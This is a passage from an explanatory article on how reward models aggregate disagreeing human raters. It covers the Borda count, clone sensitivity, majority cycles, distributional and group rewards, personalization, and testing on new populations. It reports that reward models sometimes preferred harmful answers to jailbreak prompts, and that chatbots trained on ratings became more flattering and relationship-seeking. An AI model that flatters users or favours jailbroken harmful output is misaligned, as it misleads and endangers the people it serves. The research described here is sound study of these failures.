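The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for item i, and the right side is its actual number of wins. The fitted scores must reproduce each item's total wins but need not match its result against each opponent.

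We can turn the totals into a ranking by adding an imaginary comparison of each item with itself, which counts as half a win on both sides. The left side for item i is then f(r_i), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r_j) over all items j. Because f is the same for every item and increases with t, an item with more wins must have a higher score. Ranking items by their average share of wins is the Borda count, so the reward ranks them in Borda order.

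Halpern and colleagues trace the matching condition to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the Borda result for raters whose differences are not in the reward model's input. Developers often add a penalty on large scores, partly because an item that won every comparison would otherwise have an infinite score. With the penalty, predicted and actual wins no longer match exactly, but the order of the items stays the same.

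### When the majority's favorite comes second

Suppose that 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, while 40% rank them B, C, A, and that everyone chooses accordingly. A then beats both other answers by 60% to 40%, and B always beats C. The Borda scores are

A: (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6

B: (0.4 + 1.0)/2 = 0.7

C: (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2

With C's reward set to 0, the fitted rewards are about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B. They reproduce each answer's total wins but get all three comparisons wrong by about 18 percentage points:

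| Comparison | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts that B beats A about 58% of the time, but the actual rate is 40%. If the developers remove C, only the 60–40 split between A and B is left, and A scores about 0.41 higher than B. This reverses their ranking, even though each rater's choice between A and B was independent of C.

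B's lead also depends on how often the developers sample each pair. If more than half of all comparisons are between A and B, A comes out ahead. A also comes out ahead if the developers clean the data by recording only the majority's choice for each pair before fitting the reward, as many prominent AI projects do, according to Halpern and colleagues. A then has two wins, B has one and C has none. Ranking options by how many majority contests they win is called the Copeland rule.

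Further training can turn a small gap in reward into a large gap in behavior. In the ideal case, the trained model's chance of writing an answer is proportional to the earlier model's chance multiplied by exp(βr), where a larger β means a weaker penalty on drifting from the earlier model. If the earlier model wrote A and B equally often, the trained model would write B about 1.4 times as often as A when β is 1 and about 21 times as often when β is 10, even though 60% of raters prefer A.

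Raters can also be divided because they received different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which raters sometimes chose the more helpful response and sometimes the less harmful one. They trained reward models on each kind of choice and on both together, then tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

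| Training choices | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Picked the more helpful answer to an ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness but still preferred the harmful answer a quarter of the time. Its training data did not record which instruction each rater had followed, so it had to fit both kinds of choice with one score. (The team also proposes a reward model that predicts a spread of scores instead of a single number.)

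### Near-duplicate answers

Language models often write the same answer in several wordings, and these near-duplicates can change the Borda order. Suppose that raters in the example are equally likely to choose either of two versions of the same answer:

| Answers compared | Borda score of A | Borda score of B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.60 | 0.40 | A |
| A, B and C | 0.60 | 0.70 | B |
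| Four versions of A, plus B and C | 0.54 | 0.52 | A |
| A, four versions of B, and C | 0.60 | 0.58 | A |
| A, B and four versions of C | 0.60 | 0.88 | B |

Adding versions of A or B helps A, because it adds comparisons between A and B, which A tends to win. Adding versions of C helps B. Averaging separate ratings avoids this problem, because adding a slide doesn't change how the other slides' averages are calculated. Raters may still use the scale differently when the set changes.

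Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that the standard fit is sensitive even to approximate copies. They propose weighting each answer based on how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other answer in the set. Answers in a crowded region share that region's weight, so adding another paraphrase changes little. In a test with one prompt, where language models rather than people made the choices, adding near-duplicates changed the standard reward much more than the weighted one.

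The remedy requires measuring how similar two answers are. A measure based on wording might treat "take both medicines" and "don't take both medicines" as near-duplicates, so developers who use the remedy must decide which differences between answers matter.

### How a linear reward can overrule everyone

When each answer has its own score, the Borda count guarantees that if every rater prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher score, a property economists call Pareto optimality. A reward model that computes scores from an answer's features can violate it. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves this for linear rewards, which score each answer by a weighted sum of a fixed set of features.

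An invented example shows how this can happen. Answers P, Q, R and S contain different numbers of jokes and facts, and S is blank. For 60% of raters, a joke is worth 1 point and a fact 2. For the other 40%, a joke is worth −6 and a fact 1. Each rater always chooses the answer with more points by their own scoring.

| Answer | Jokes | Facts | Points for the 60% | Points for the 40% | Fitted linear reward |
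|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 50 | 120 | −70 | 0.56 |
| Q | 10 | 50 | 110 | −10 | 0.36 |
| R | 9 | 51 | 111 | −3 | 0.34 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Answer R is answer Q with one joke replaced by a fact, and every rater prefers R. But the best-fitting linear reward adds about 0.020 for each joke and 0.003 for each fact, so it ranks Q above R. Reversing that order by changing the weights would barely improve the fit for Q and R, which differ by one joke and one fact, and would worsen it for pairs that differ by ten or twenty jokes. If each answer had its own score, the Borda order would put R first and Q last.

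Ge and colleagues' theorem covers the Bradley-Terry loss and many similar ones, and it holds even when a weighted sum of the same features can reproduce each rater's ranking. The theorem proves that such failures can occur, but not that they are common. Developers also often train the features along with the weights, which the linear model doesn't allow. Halpern and colleagues write that *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) extended the result to more flexible reward models.

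Some methods prevent the failure. Ge and colleagues designed a voting rule for linear rewards that never overrules a unanimous preference and follows the majority on every pair whenever a linear reward can. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) reports that Hollender and Kraiczy enforced both properties by reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss. A more recent algorithm, from *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), reduces violations of both properties compared with the ordinary linear fit, in simulated and real data.

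### Majority cycles

Sometimes no ranking can follow the majority on every pair. Suppose that a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Each rater is consistent, but the majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in the 18th century.

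Dong and colleagues use such a cycle to show why one score per answer can't fit the ratings. In the Bradley-Terry model, a two-thirds majority requires a gap of ln 2, or about 0.69, between two scores. The three gaps around the cycle would have to add up to about 2.08, but (r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) is always 0. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

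They also found that a more detailed reward model can make the problem worse. A model that cannot distinguish A from C has to give them the same score, which loses information but also hides the cycle. As the team let the model distinguish more answers, it lost less information, but there were more comparisons that no single score could fit. In tests on simulated choices, joke ratings and sushi rankings, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

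It is less clear how common cycles are in practice. Dong and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of raters grows. This result must also depend on other assumptions, because with three answers and random rankings, the chance of a cycle levels off at about 9%. Cycles should be rarer still where raters share a strong preference.

### What single choices cannot reveal

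Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a U.S. aid program for low-income students. A minority may need the grant to afford college. Paired choices record how many users prefer each answer, but not how much the difference matters to them.

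Suppose that 60% of choices favor leaving out the grant. Two different populations could produce this result. In one, every user has a gap of 0.41 between the two answers, in favor of leaving it out. In the other, 82% of users have a gap of 1 in favor of leaving it out, and 18% have a gap of 6 in favor of including it, so the average gap favors including it by 0.26. A developer could not determine which population made the choices, even with unlimited data of this kind.

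Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average preference from such data. Procaccia and colleagues showed that the error in the average can be arbitrarily large even with two raters and two answers. These results matter only if the average is the right target, which requires comparing one person's gap of 6 with another person's gap of 1.

Halpern and colleagues also report how large the loss from the missing information can be. Suppose each rater's liking for an answer lies between 0 and 1, and η measures how reliably raters choose the answer they like more. If η is large, the best answer's average liking can be at least about η times that of the answer with the highest reward. No method that uses one comparison per rater can guarantee a ratio below about η/2, so part of the loss comes from the data, whatever rule the developer uses. These are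 worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller.

Single choices between two answers can also fail to show which kinds of raters exist. Suppose half of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, so a single reward model gives all three answers the same score. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, even though all raters now put A in the middle instead of B.

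A second choice from each rater would distinguish these populations. Raters who pick A over B would also pick B over C in the population where B is in the middle, but C over B in the other. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the full mix of raters. Raheja and Pochhi cite a stricter result, which requires rankings of at least three responses. The results rest on different assumptions, but neither allows a developer to recover the mix from one choice per anonymous rater. Many raters already make dozens of choices, so developers could start by recording which choices came from the same person.

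### Measuring strength of preference with response times

In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) propose to recover the average preference without identifying individual raters, by recording how long each choice takes. They use the drift-diffusion model, a standard psychological model of decisions between two options. In this model, a rater's evidence starts at 0 and fluctuates randomly while drifting toward the preferred answer at speed v, which represents the strength of the preference. The rater chooses when the evidence reaches a boundary at b or −b.

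Without the times, the chance of choosing the preferred answer is σ(2bv), which is the Bradley-Terry formula. The times add information because strong preferences tend to produce fast choices. The average time is

(b/v) × tanh(bv)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. If b is 0.5 in the college example, users with a gap of 6 take only about 36% as long as users with a gap of 1. In the divided population, choices to include the grant would therefore be noticeably faster than choices to leave it out.

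To estimate b, the method counts choices for one answer as positive and choices for the other as negative, then takes an average weighted heavily toward the fastest choices. Echenique and colleagues proved that this estimate approaches the true average preference as the number of raters grows, even if each rater makes only one choice.

They tested it on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller payment today and a larger one up to a year later. The target was the average of the preferences estimated separately for each person. With 5,000 anonymous choices, both methods came close to the target, and the new one came closer. Its cosine similarity to the target was about 0.998, an error of about 4 degrees, compared with 0.993 to 0.994, or 6 to 7 degrees, for the ordinary fit.

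AI answers would be a harder test because reading two essays takes much longer than comparing two payments, and reading speed has little to do with strength of preference. The main theory also assumes that all raters share the same boundary. If they don't, a careful rater with strong views might look indifferent, while one who skims might seem to have strong preferences. The team discusses adjustments for both problems in an appendix but has not tested the method on AI answers. Standard preference datasets don't record response times, though collecting them would be easy.

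### The case for a single reward

A single reward works well when people largely share the same preferences. For example, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that it ranks answers by their average value if individual departures from that average are independent across answers and equally variable for every answer. The guarantee doesn't apply when some items divide people more than others, as the bull terrier did compared with the bookshop. It also doesn't cover group tastes that affect many items, such as a dislike of all pine plantations.

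The Borda count is a respectable way to choose an answer even when raters are divided. It uses only each rater's ranking, so stronger feelings don't give a rater more influence. In the 60–40 example, everyone ranks B first or second, while 40% of raters put A last. A town choosing one design for a park might reasonably prefer a design ranked like B. Whether B should win is partly a question of values, but the prediction that B beats A 58% of the time is a factual claim, and it is still wrong.

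Critics reply that the Borda count can favor bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. It can also reward raters for misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who prefer A pretended to rank B last, the Borda scores would become 0.6 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.4 for B, and A would win. This would be hard to organize among scattered, anonymous raters, but easier for a group that knew which answers the developers were comparing.

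Developers can partly check whether one score per answer is enough by having many people judge the same pairs and comparing the share who prefer each answer with the share the model predicts. Errors of 18 points, as in the 60–40 example, would show that one score per answer does not fit. Small errors would not prove that people agree, because one score per answer also fits perfectly when two opposed groups split the vote evenly on every pair.

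## Choosing what to learn when raters still disagree

When one score per answer doesn't fit the votes, a developer has to decide what the AI system should learn instead. The right choice depends on why the raters disagree:

| Cause of disagreement | Typical sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | People change their answers on a second asking, in no particular direction | More raters |
| Non-attitudes | Scores jump around on items that give people nothing to prefer, such as greetings | A tie option, or leaving those items out |
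| Different readings of the question | The gap closes when everyone gets the same explanation | A clearer question |
| Group taste | Members of a group side together on many items | Giving the model the context or the group |
| Personal taste | People repeat their own choices but differ from others in their group | Learning from each user |
| Conflict over a common rule | The disagreement is stable, and everyone has to live with one answer | An explicit collective decision |

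Suppose raters split 60–40 over whether a reply to a grieving user should mention faith. If many switch sides a week later, the developer needs more raters. If they agree once they learn that the user goes to church, the prompt lacked context. If raters firmly want different kinds of replies for themselves, the system can learn each user's preference. But if they are deciding what a public school's chatbot may tell its pupils, learning each pupil's preference won't resolve the disagreement, because the school needs one policy.

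Raters usually disagree for several reasons at once. Separating those reasons requires repeat answers from the same rater, several judgments of the same pair, and an ID for each rater. Few preference datasets have all three.

### The case for removing contested pairs

The simplest response is to drop the pairs that people disagree about. The best evidence for this comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), for which Liu, Zeng and colleagues gathered 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million. Human annotators checked a small part of the data, using search engines and AI tools, and discarded pairs when they couldn't tell which answer was better. AI judges and reward models, guided by the human labels, then sorted the rest.

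The largest reward model trained on the result has 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which is nearly nine times its size. In tests on an earlier version of the data, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to the small starting set brought no improvement.

Liu and colleagues also found that reward models trained on a mix of opposed preferences tended to learn spurious cues, such as text format. This makes sense, because if half of the raters favor blunt answers and half favor gentle ones, bluntness doesn't predict their choices. An accidental pattern in the sample, such as more bullet points in the preferred answers, may then predict them better. The team gives no figures for this effect and describes it as under-studied.

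The benchmarks may favor filtering because their pairs tend to have a clear winner. But the model also scored 77.3% on a benchmark of real users' choices, against 64.2% for the earlier model, and that result is harder to dismiss.

Even so, the results don't show that developers should discard honest disagreement. When the team reversed the labels on some of the discarded pairs and added them back, the average score rose to 88.6, so those pairs were probably mislabeled rather than contested. The data also suit filtering unusually well, since about 73% of the prompts ask for information or code and only 6% of the pairs are highly controversial. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol may miss minority preferences.

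Contradictory labels can still be useful for matters of taste. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) found that training on every preference label about how engaging a chatbot is, including conflicting ones, worked well. The paper suggests that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a narrower filter that removes only labels that contradict the recorded order of a pair and keeps disagreement about how much better the preferred answer is. This may still treat an honest preference for the other answer as a mistake.

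### Hateful or merely offensive

Filtering and majority votes are riskier when people disagree about where to draw a line. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studied HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 online posts. Three crowdworkers labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and disagreed on nearly half. For 405 (42.6%) of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, the workers disagreed only about whether the post was hate speech or offensive.

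The team describes this as a concentration at the boundary, which slightly overstates the result. If every dispute involved two labels and each pair were equally common, the share would be 33%. The significance test also compares how often workers disputed posts in each category, not which labels they disagreed over.

Better evidence that carelessness was not the main cause comes from the words workers highlighted to justify their labels. In 58% of cases where two workers chose different labels for a boundary post, at least half of the words that either one highlighted were highlighted by both. These workers apparently noticed many of the same words but drew the line between labels in different places.

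The team then trained three classifiers on the data:

| Training method | Accuracy, undisputed posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Average confidence in boundary errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71% |
| Share of workers choosing each label | 80.2% | 57.7% | 65% |
| A prediction for each worker, then averaged | 82.6% | 54.5% | 50% |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that better training can't repair these labels and that people must label the posts differently. But they measured accuracy against the majority label, which is the standard they criticize. When three workers split two to one, a randomly chosen worker matches the majority only 67% of the time. A classifier that correctly predicts such a split also scores no higher than one that gives the majority label a probability of 100%. The last column is more informative because it shows that training on majority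 labels produced the most confident mistakes.

The team recommends replacing the labels with a graded scale of harm, perhaps from 1 to 5, which would record how serious people think a post is. A platform that removes hateful posts would still need to choose a cutoff, and that means deciding on a common rule.

### Predicting how the votes split

Instead of picking a winner, a model can predict what share of people would choose each answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained AI judges to do this even when each pair had only one vote. The judge reports a probability p that a person prefers answer B and earns a reward of

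1 − (p − y)²

where y is 1 if the rater chose B and 0 otherwise. If 70% of people prefer B, a judge that reports 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, while one that reports 1 earns 0.70. The average reward is always highest when p equals the true share, so exaggerating the majority doesn't pay.

With 50,000 votes in total, collecting one vote on each of 50,000 pairs produced better predictions than collecting ten votes on each of 5,000 pairs. The team also used a different training method for each, so the number of pairs may not be the only reason. For one judge, training reduced the mean squared error from 0.116 to 0.076. That is still a typical error of about 28 percentage points, partly because the team measured the true shares with only ten votes. Rescaling the untrained judge's confidence was enough to reduce the error to 0.084. The votes came from Google's Gemini model playing random personas,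 so the experiment doesn't show how well the method predicts disagreement among people.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set of weighted reward models. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the models that score one answer higher equals the share of people who prefer that answer. In the earlier case, 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. Two reward models with those rankings and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 match all three vote shares exactly, which a single Bradley-Terry reward could not do.

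The team trains the models one after another, each on the errors that the earlier ones left. On four datasets, sets of only two to four models predicted new vote shares better than any single model that gives yes-or-no verdicts. Such single models are easy to beat on close votes. If people split 60–40, their squared error is at least 0.16, while a single Bradley-Terry model that predicts 60% has an error of zero. The real advantage of a set is that each model represents a consistent point of view. A developer can train a chatbot on each model and show users several answers or let them choose a chatbot.

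The method works without rater IDs, though it needs several votes per pair and can't reveal which groups exist. Halpern and colleagues add that, on highly contested issues, a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer than answers that mirror the population.

### Predicting a spread of scores

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed, gives each answer a range of scores. In one version, the scores follow a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and

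P(a beats b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. A large σ suggests that people's judgments of an answer depend on something missing from the data, such as who the rater is.

The team summarizes this with r², the share of variation in the scores that comes from differences between the answers' mean scores. It was 0.89 for choices about helpfulness and 0.77 for choices about harmlessness, but only 0.53 when the team mixed the two. From the low figure, a developer could suspect that raters had followed different instructions, even without a record of the instructions.

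The spread of scores also allows more cautious choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked answers by the bottom 1% of their scores instead of the mean. For a reward model that predicts probabilities for a fixed list of scores, this reduced the share of jailbreak prompts on which the harmful answer ranked higher from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary prompts. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25.1% of the jailbreak prompts. But ranking this way also penalizes any answer that divides people, including a faith-based reply that some grieving users would value most.

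Another weakness is that paired choices don't determine the scale of the scores. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the predicted choices unchanged. They solve this by adding two coarse labels for each answer, for example whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good.

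Suppose people's scores for an answer follow a normal curve, and a person finds the answer acceptable if their score is above 0 and good if it is above 1. If 84% of people find an answer acceptable and 50% find it good, its scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the figures for another answer are 69% and 50%, its mean is also 1 but its standard deviation is 2. A direct comparison of the two answers would split 50–50 and would not show this difference in spread.

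In the team's tests, the extra labels came from AI models. Reward models trained on one dataset of split votes improved on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, from 71.7% to between 78% and 82%. But on real users' choices, two of the three new versions scored 56.3% and 58.2%, below the ordinary model's 59.3%. Training on other datasets brought small gains on users' choices. Some of the improvement may come from the AI models' ability to recognize good answers rather than from a better account of disagreement.

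A normal curve also has only one peak, so it fits badly when people either love or hate an answer. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) allows more flexible shapes. Its predicted distributions had several peaks more often when ratings were more polarized.

### Protecting the worst-off group

If raters fall into groups with different tastes, a developer can fit a reward model to each group. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) infer the groups from people's choices using expectation-maximization, which alternates between assigning people to the reward model that best fits their choices and refitting each model to the people assigned to it. This works only if the data link several choices to the same person. The team then trains the AI system to maximize the lowest expected reward among the groups.

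In one demonstration, most of the simulated raters wanted positive movie reviews, and a minority wanted short ones. A system trained on a single reward learned to write positive reviews but not to keep them short. This is an easy case for the worst-off rule, because a review can be both positive and short. When groups want opposite things, any single answer will disappoint one of them.

The rule also has to compare one group's scores with another's, which can't be done from paired choices. Suppose group A's reward is 1 for answer X and 0 for Y, and group B's is 0 for X and 1 for Y. Adding 5 to both of B's scores changes none of the predicted choices, but A now has the lower score for both answers, so the rule picks A's favorite. The developer has to choose a common zero point, which can change the result.

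*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) instead compares groups by their loss, a measure of how badly the model fits each group's choices. This creates a different problem if the members of one group answer at random, because their average loss can't fall below 0.69, whatever the model does. A group whose choices are 90% predictable could have a loss of 0.33, but training would neglect it until its loss also reached 0.69, which is no better than guessing.

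Helping the worst-off group can also make results worse on average. The same paper therefore suggests minimizing

(1 − χ) × average loss + χ × worst group's loss

where χ runs from 0 (only the average matters) to 1 (only the worst-off group matters). *Projection Optimization* (2025) similarly treats the worst-off rule as one end of a family of rules. In both cases, the developer has to choose the setting.

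### Learning from each user

Group rewards can't capture tastes that are mostly personal. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested personal training on the people it was meant for. They went back to the 1,500 people who had rated AI answers for the PRISM dataset two years earlier, and 530 of them, from 52 countries, talked with four chatbots without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary version of Llama, and the second received a description of the user in its instructions. The team trained the third on everyone's pooled ratings and the fourth on the same ratings plus each rater's ID, so that it could learn a separate set of numbers for each user.

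People preferred both trained chatbots to the other two, but the personal one did only marginally better than the pooled one. One reason may be that a person's question already reveals much of what they want, so a pooled model can adapt to the question without knowing the user.

The small amount of data per user probably matters too. *EXACT* (2026) counts about 19.5 comparisons per PRISM user. When it fitted a separate reward model to each of ten users, the models picked the user's preferred answer 50–59% of the time, depending on the base model. A pooled reward model in *P-GenRM* (2026) reached 63%, though on a different selection of the data. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) tries to reduce the data needed by training a shared starting point on many users, then adjusting it with a few examples from a new user.

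Many tests of personal rewards are easier than real use. *PEARL* (2026) leaves out near-ties and incomplete sets of answers, which removes more than 80% of PRISM's interactions. The three benchmarks in *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) construct or simulate their users. Kirk and colleagues tested simulation by having GPT-4o play each of their participants. Overall, the simulated users ranked the four chatbots much as people did, but they predicted individual choices much less accurately than each person's own earlier choices did.

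Training on people's ratings also made the chatbots more flattering, wordier and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. People rated these traits highly in short conversations, but they may not want them in a chatbot they use for years. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) has a language model help users reflect on their values before it learns a personal reward. This could help people who have not yet formed a preference, though the model could also steer them toward one.

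### Choosing a jury

When one decision has to apply to everyone, someone must decide whose judgments count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) makes that choice an explicit step. A developer first allocates the seats on a jury to people with certain characteristics. For each new item, a model predicts how every rater in the dataset would judge it. The system then draws many juries that fit the allocation and reports a typical verdict.

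Suppose 80% of group A and 30% of group B would call a comment hateful. On a jury with four members of A and eight of B, 47% of jurors would call it hateful on average. With five members of A and seven of B, the average would be 51%, so replacing one juror can change the verdict.

The method requires each rater's ID and characteristics, and enough of their judgments to predict how they would respond to something new. If the dataset includes only three members of a group, the same three people will fill all of that group's jury seats. Unlike members of a real jury, predicted jurors also can't hear one another's arguments.

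Using a voting rule involves similar choices. Standard training already ranks answers roughly by Borda count, but a rule based on head-to-head majority votes might pick a different winner. An organization that needs a common policy should decide who votes, how much each vote counts and which rule applies before it knows which option each rule would favor.

### Two answers with the same mean

These methods can disagree even when the ratings are perfectly accurate. Suppose everyone gives answer X a 6 out of 10, while half give answer Y a 10 and the other half give it a 2. Both answers have a mean of 6.

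| Rule | Choice | Rating from people who love Y | Rating from people who hate Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | Tie | 6 or 10 | 6 or 2 |
| Worst-off group | X for everyone | 6 | 6 |
| Personal reward | Y for those who love it, X for the rest | 10 | 6 |

A small change in the share of raters who love Y breaks the tie. If 51% love it, its mean rises to 6.08 and it wins, but if 49% do, its mean falls to 5.92 and X wins. The worst-off rule would still choose X if 99% of people loved Y. In a group of 100, 99 people would each get four points less than they would with Y so that one person could get four points more.

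The personal reward looks best, with an average rating of 8, but only if the system correctly identifies who loves Y. If it identifies each person's group correctly 60% of the time, people who love Y give an average rating of 8.4 and people who hate it give 4.4. The overall average is 6.4, slightly better than giving everyone X. But the people who hate Y are worse off than with X, because the system sometimes gives them Y by mistake.

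### What this means for value learning

Value learning is the attempt to have AI systems infer what people value, often from their choices. The example shows a limit on what these systems can infer from ratings. A rating of 2 could mean that Y bored someone or that it insulted their religion. Most people would find it easier to accept choosing the option with the highest mean in the first case than in the second, but the ratings are the same in both.

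Even a perfect preference dataset is evidence only of what its raters value when they answer a particular question. For example, a system trained on the beauty ratings of Ribe's pro-logging group would have misjudged which kinds of forest management the group would accept.

Suppose a developer knew exactly how much each group valued every answer, on a common scale. A single decision for everyone might then maximize

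w_A × r_A + w_B × r_B

where r_A and r_B are the groups' rewards and w_A and w_B are their weights. The weights could reflect the size of each group, treat the groups equally or favor the people with the most at stake. Each of these fits the ratings equally well, because the ratings show what people prefer, not how much each person should count. Choosing the weights is a moral decision. The developer could ask people which weights they want, but would then have to decide how to count those answers.

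*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) examines what it means to align AI with "the people" when their preferences differ. It notes that even maximizing the average reward may require information that is often missing, such as who each rater is. If a developer doesn't state how to weight different people's preferences, the mix of raters it happened to recruit sets the weights.

Personalization avoids the choice between raters' preferences only when an answer affects nobody but the user. Someone who likes short replies can have them without imposing them on others. But a chatbot might also learn that a user enjoys insulting messages about a coworker, who never gets to rate them. The developer needs a limit that applies to every user, and other users' ratings of their own conversations won't show where to set it.

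## Testing a trained model on people outside its rater pool

Most users of a finished system will never have rated anything for it, and the usual test doesn't measure how well the reward model predicts their preferences. Developers set aside perhaps a tenth of the comparisons, train the reward model on the rest, and count how often it picks the answer that the rater picked. But the same people made both sets of choices. If they all came from one country and liked long answers, the model would learn to favor length, and this would raise its test score.

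### What to leave out of training

What a test can show depends on what the developer leaves out:

| Left out of training | What a good score shows |
|---|---|
| Some comparisons | The model predicts the same people's other choices |
| Every comparison of certain items | It also works on new items |
| Every choice by certain people | It works on new people from the same population |
| Every choice by one country or profession | It works on a population it has not learned from |

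Trained models often score lower on stricter tests. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues trained a model to predict how culturally appropriate Arabic speakers would find AI answers. Raters from Egypt, Sudan, Syria, Qatar and Algeria judged answers from six AI systems. On a random sample of answers left out of training, the model's predictions correlated at 0.81 with the raters' average scores. When the team left out all the answers from one AI system at a time, the correlation fell to 0.74. Neither test left out any raters, so neither shows how well the model would predict Algerians' ratings if it were trained only on ratings from the other four countries.

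A developer could train a model on choices from four of the countries, test it on the fifth, and repeat this for each country. A low score might only mean that the fifth country's raters are hard to predict. The developer should therefore train a second model on the same number of choices, including some from the fifth country, and test both models on people from that country whose choices were in neither training set. The difference in accuracy measures the effect of leaving the country out. The same method works for professions.

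### Judging a score of 56%

Suppose a reward model picks the rater's choice 72% of the time overall. Group A made 80% of the choices and group B made 20%. The model's accuracy is 76% in group A and 56% in group B (0.8 × 76 + 0.2 × 56 = 72). Whether the lower accuracy in group B is a failure of the model depends on how much the members of group B agree with one another.

If a share p of a group prefers the more popular answer in every pair, two random members agree with probability

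p² + (1 − p)²

A model that has no information about which group member it is predicting is most accurate when it always picks the group's more popular answer. Its accuracy is then p, the share of members who chose that answer, so p is the group's ceiling.

| | Two members agree | Ceiling | Model's accuracy | Share of the possible gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 68% | 80% | 76% | 87% |
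| Group B, if its members mostly disagree | 52% | 60% | 56% | 60% |
| Group B, if its members mostly agree | 68% | 80% | 56% | 20% |

In the second row, the model has learned much of the taste that group B's members share. In the third row, group B has a clear shared taste, but the model has learned little of it.

Raters split differently on different pairs, so the ceiling lies between the agreement rate and the value in the table. If members of group B agree 52% of the time, the ceiling is between 52% and 60%, and 56% might be the best possible score. If they agree 68% of the time, the ceiling is at least 68%, so 56% is a poor score. To measure agreement, several members of group B must judge the same pairs.

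For ratings, the reliability of the average limits how well a model can predict it. Altinisik and colleagues report a correlation of 0.58 between single raters. By the Spearman-Brown formula, an average of three raters then has a reliability of 0.81, so even a perfect model would correlate with it at only about 0.90 (the square root of 0.81). Their model's correlation of 0.74 is therefore closer to the best possible result than a comparison with 1 suggests.

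Comparing a model's accuracy across groups can mislead without a ceiling for each group, which is the highest accuracy possible given how much its members agree. *AesBiasBench* (2025) compared 19 AI models' judgments of images with those of different groups of people, and 17 of the models matched women's preferences more closely than men's. The models may have learned women's taste in particular, or the women may have agreed more with one another, which would make their averages easier to match.

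### Predicting new viewers' ratings of two films

Models of visual appeal are the closest link between landscape research and reward models, because both kinds of model learn from people's ratings and then score new items. *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content* (Ekinci, Buhlmann and Kaiser, 2026) tested such a model on new people. In a laboratory in Germany, 37 people watched *Home*, a documentary with many landscapes, and 30 watched *Loving Vincent*, an animated film in the style of Van Gogh's paintings. The viewers, aged about 26 on average, moved a slider throughout the film to show how beautiful they found it.

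The team measured 12 visual features of each frame, such as colorfulness, symmetry and motion, and used them to predict the ratings. They tested the predictions on the same viewer's ratings of a new part of the film, on a viewer left out of training, and on viewers of the other film:

| Test | Effect size for *Home* viewers | Effect size for *Loving Vincent* viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Same viewer, new part of the film | 2.03 | 1.58 |
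| New viewer, same film | 2.06 | 0.66 |
| New viewer, model trained on the other film | 2.46 | 0.54 |

The effect size is the average correlation between predicted and actual ratings, divided by how much that correlation varied between viewers. It measures how consistently the predictions beat chance, not how accurate they were.

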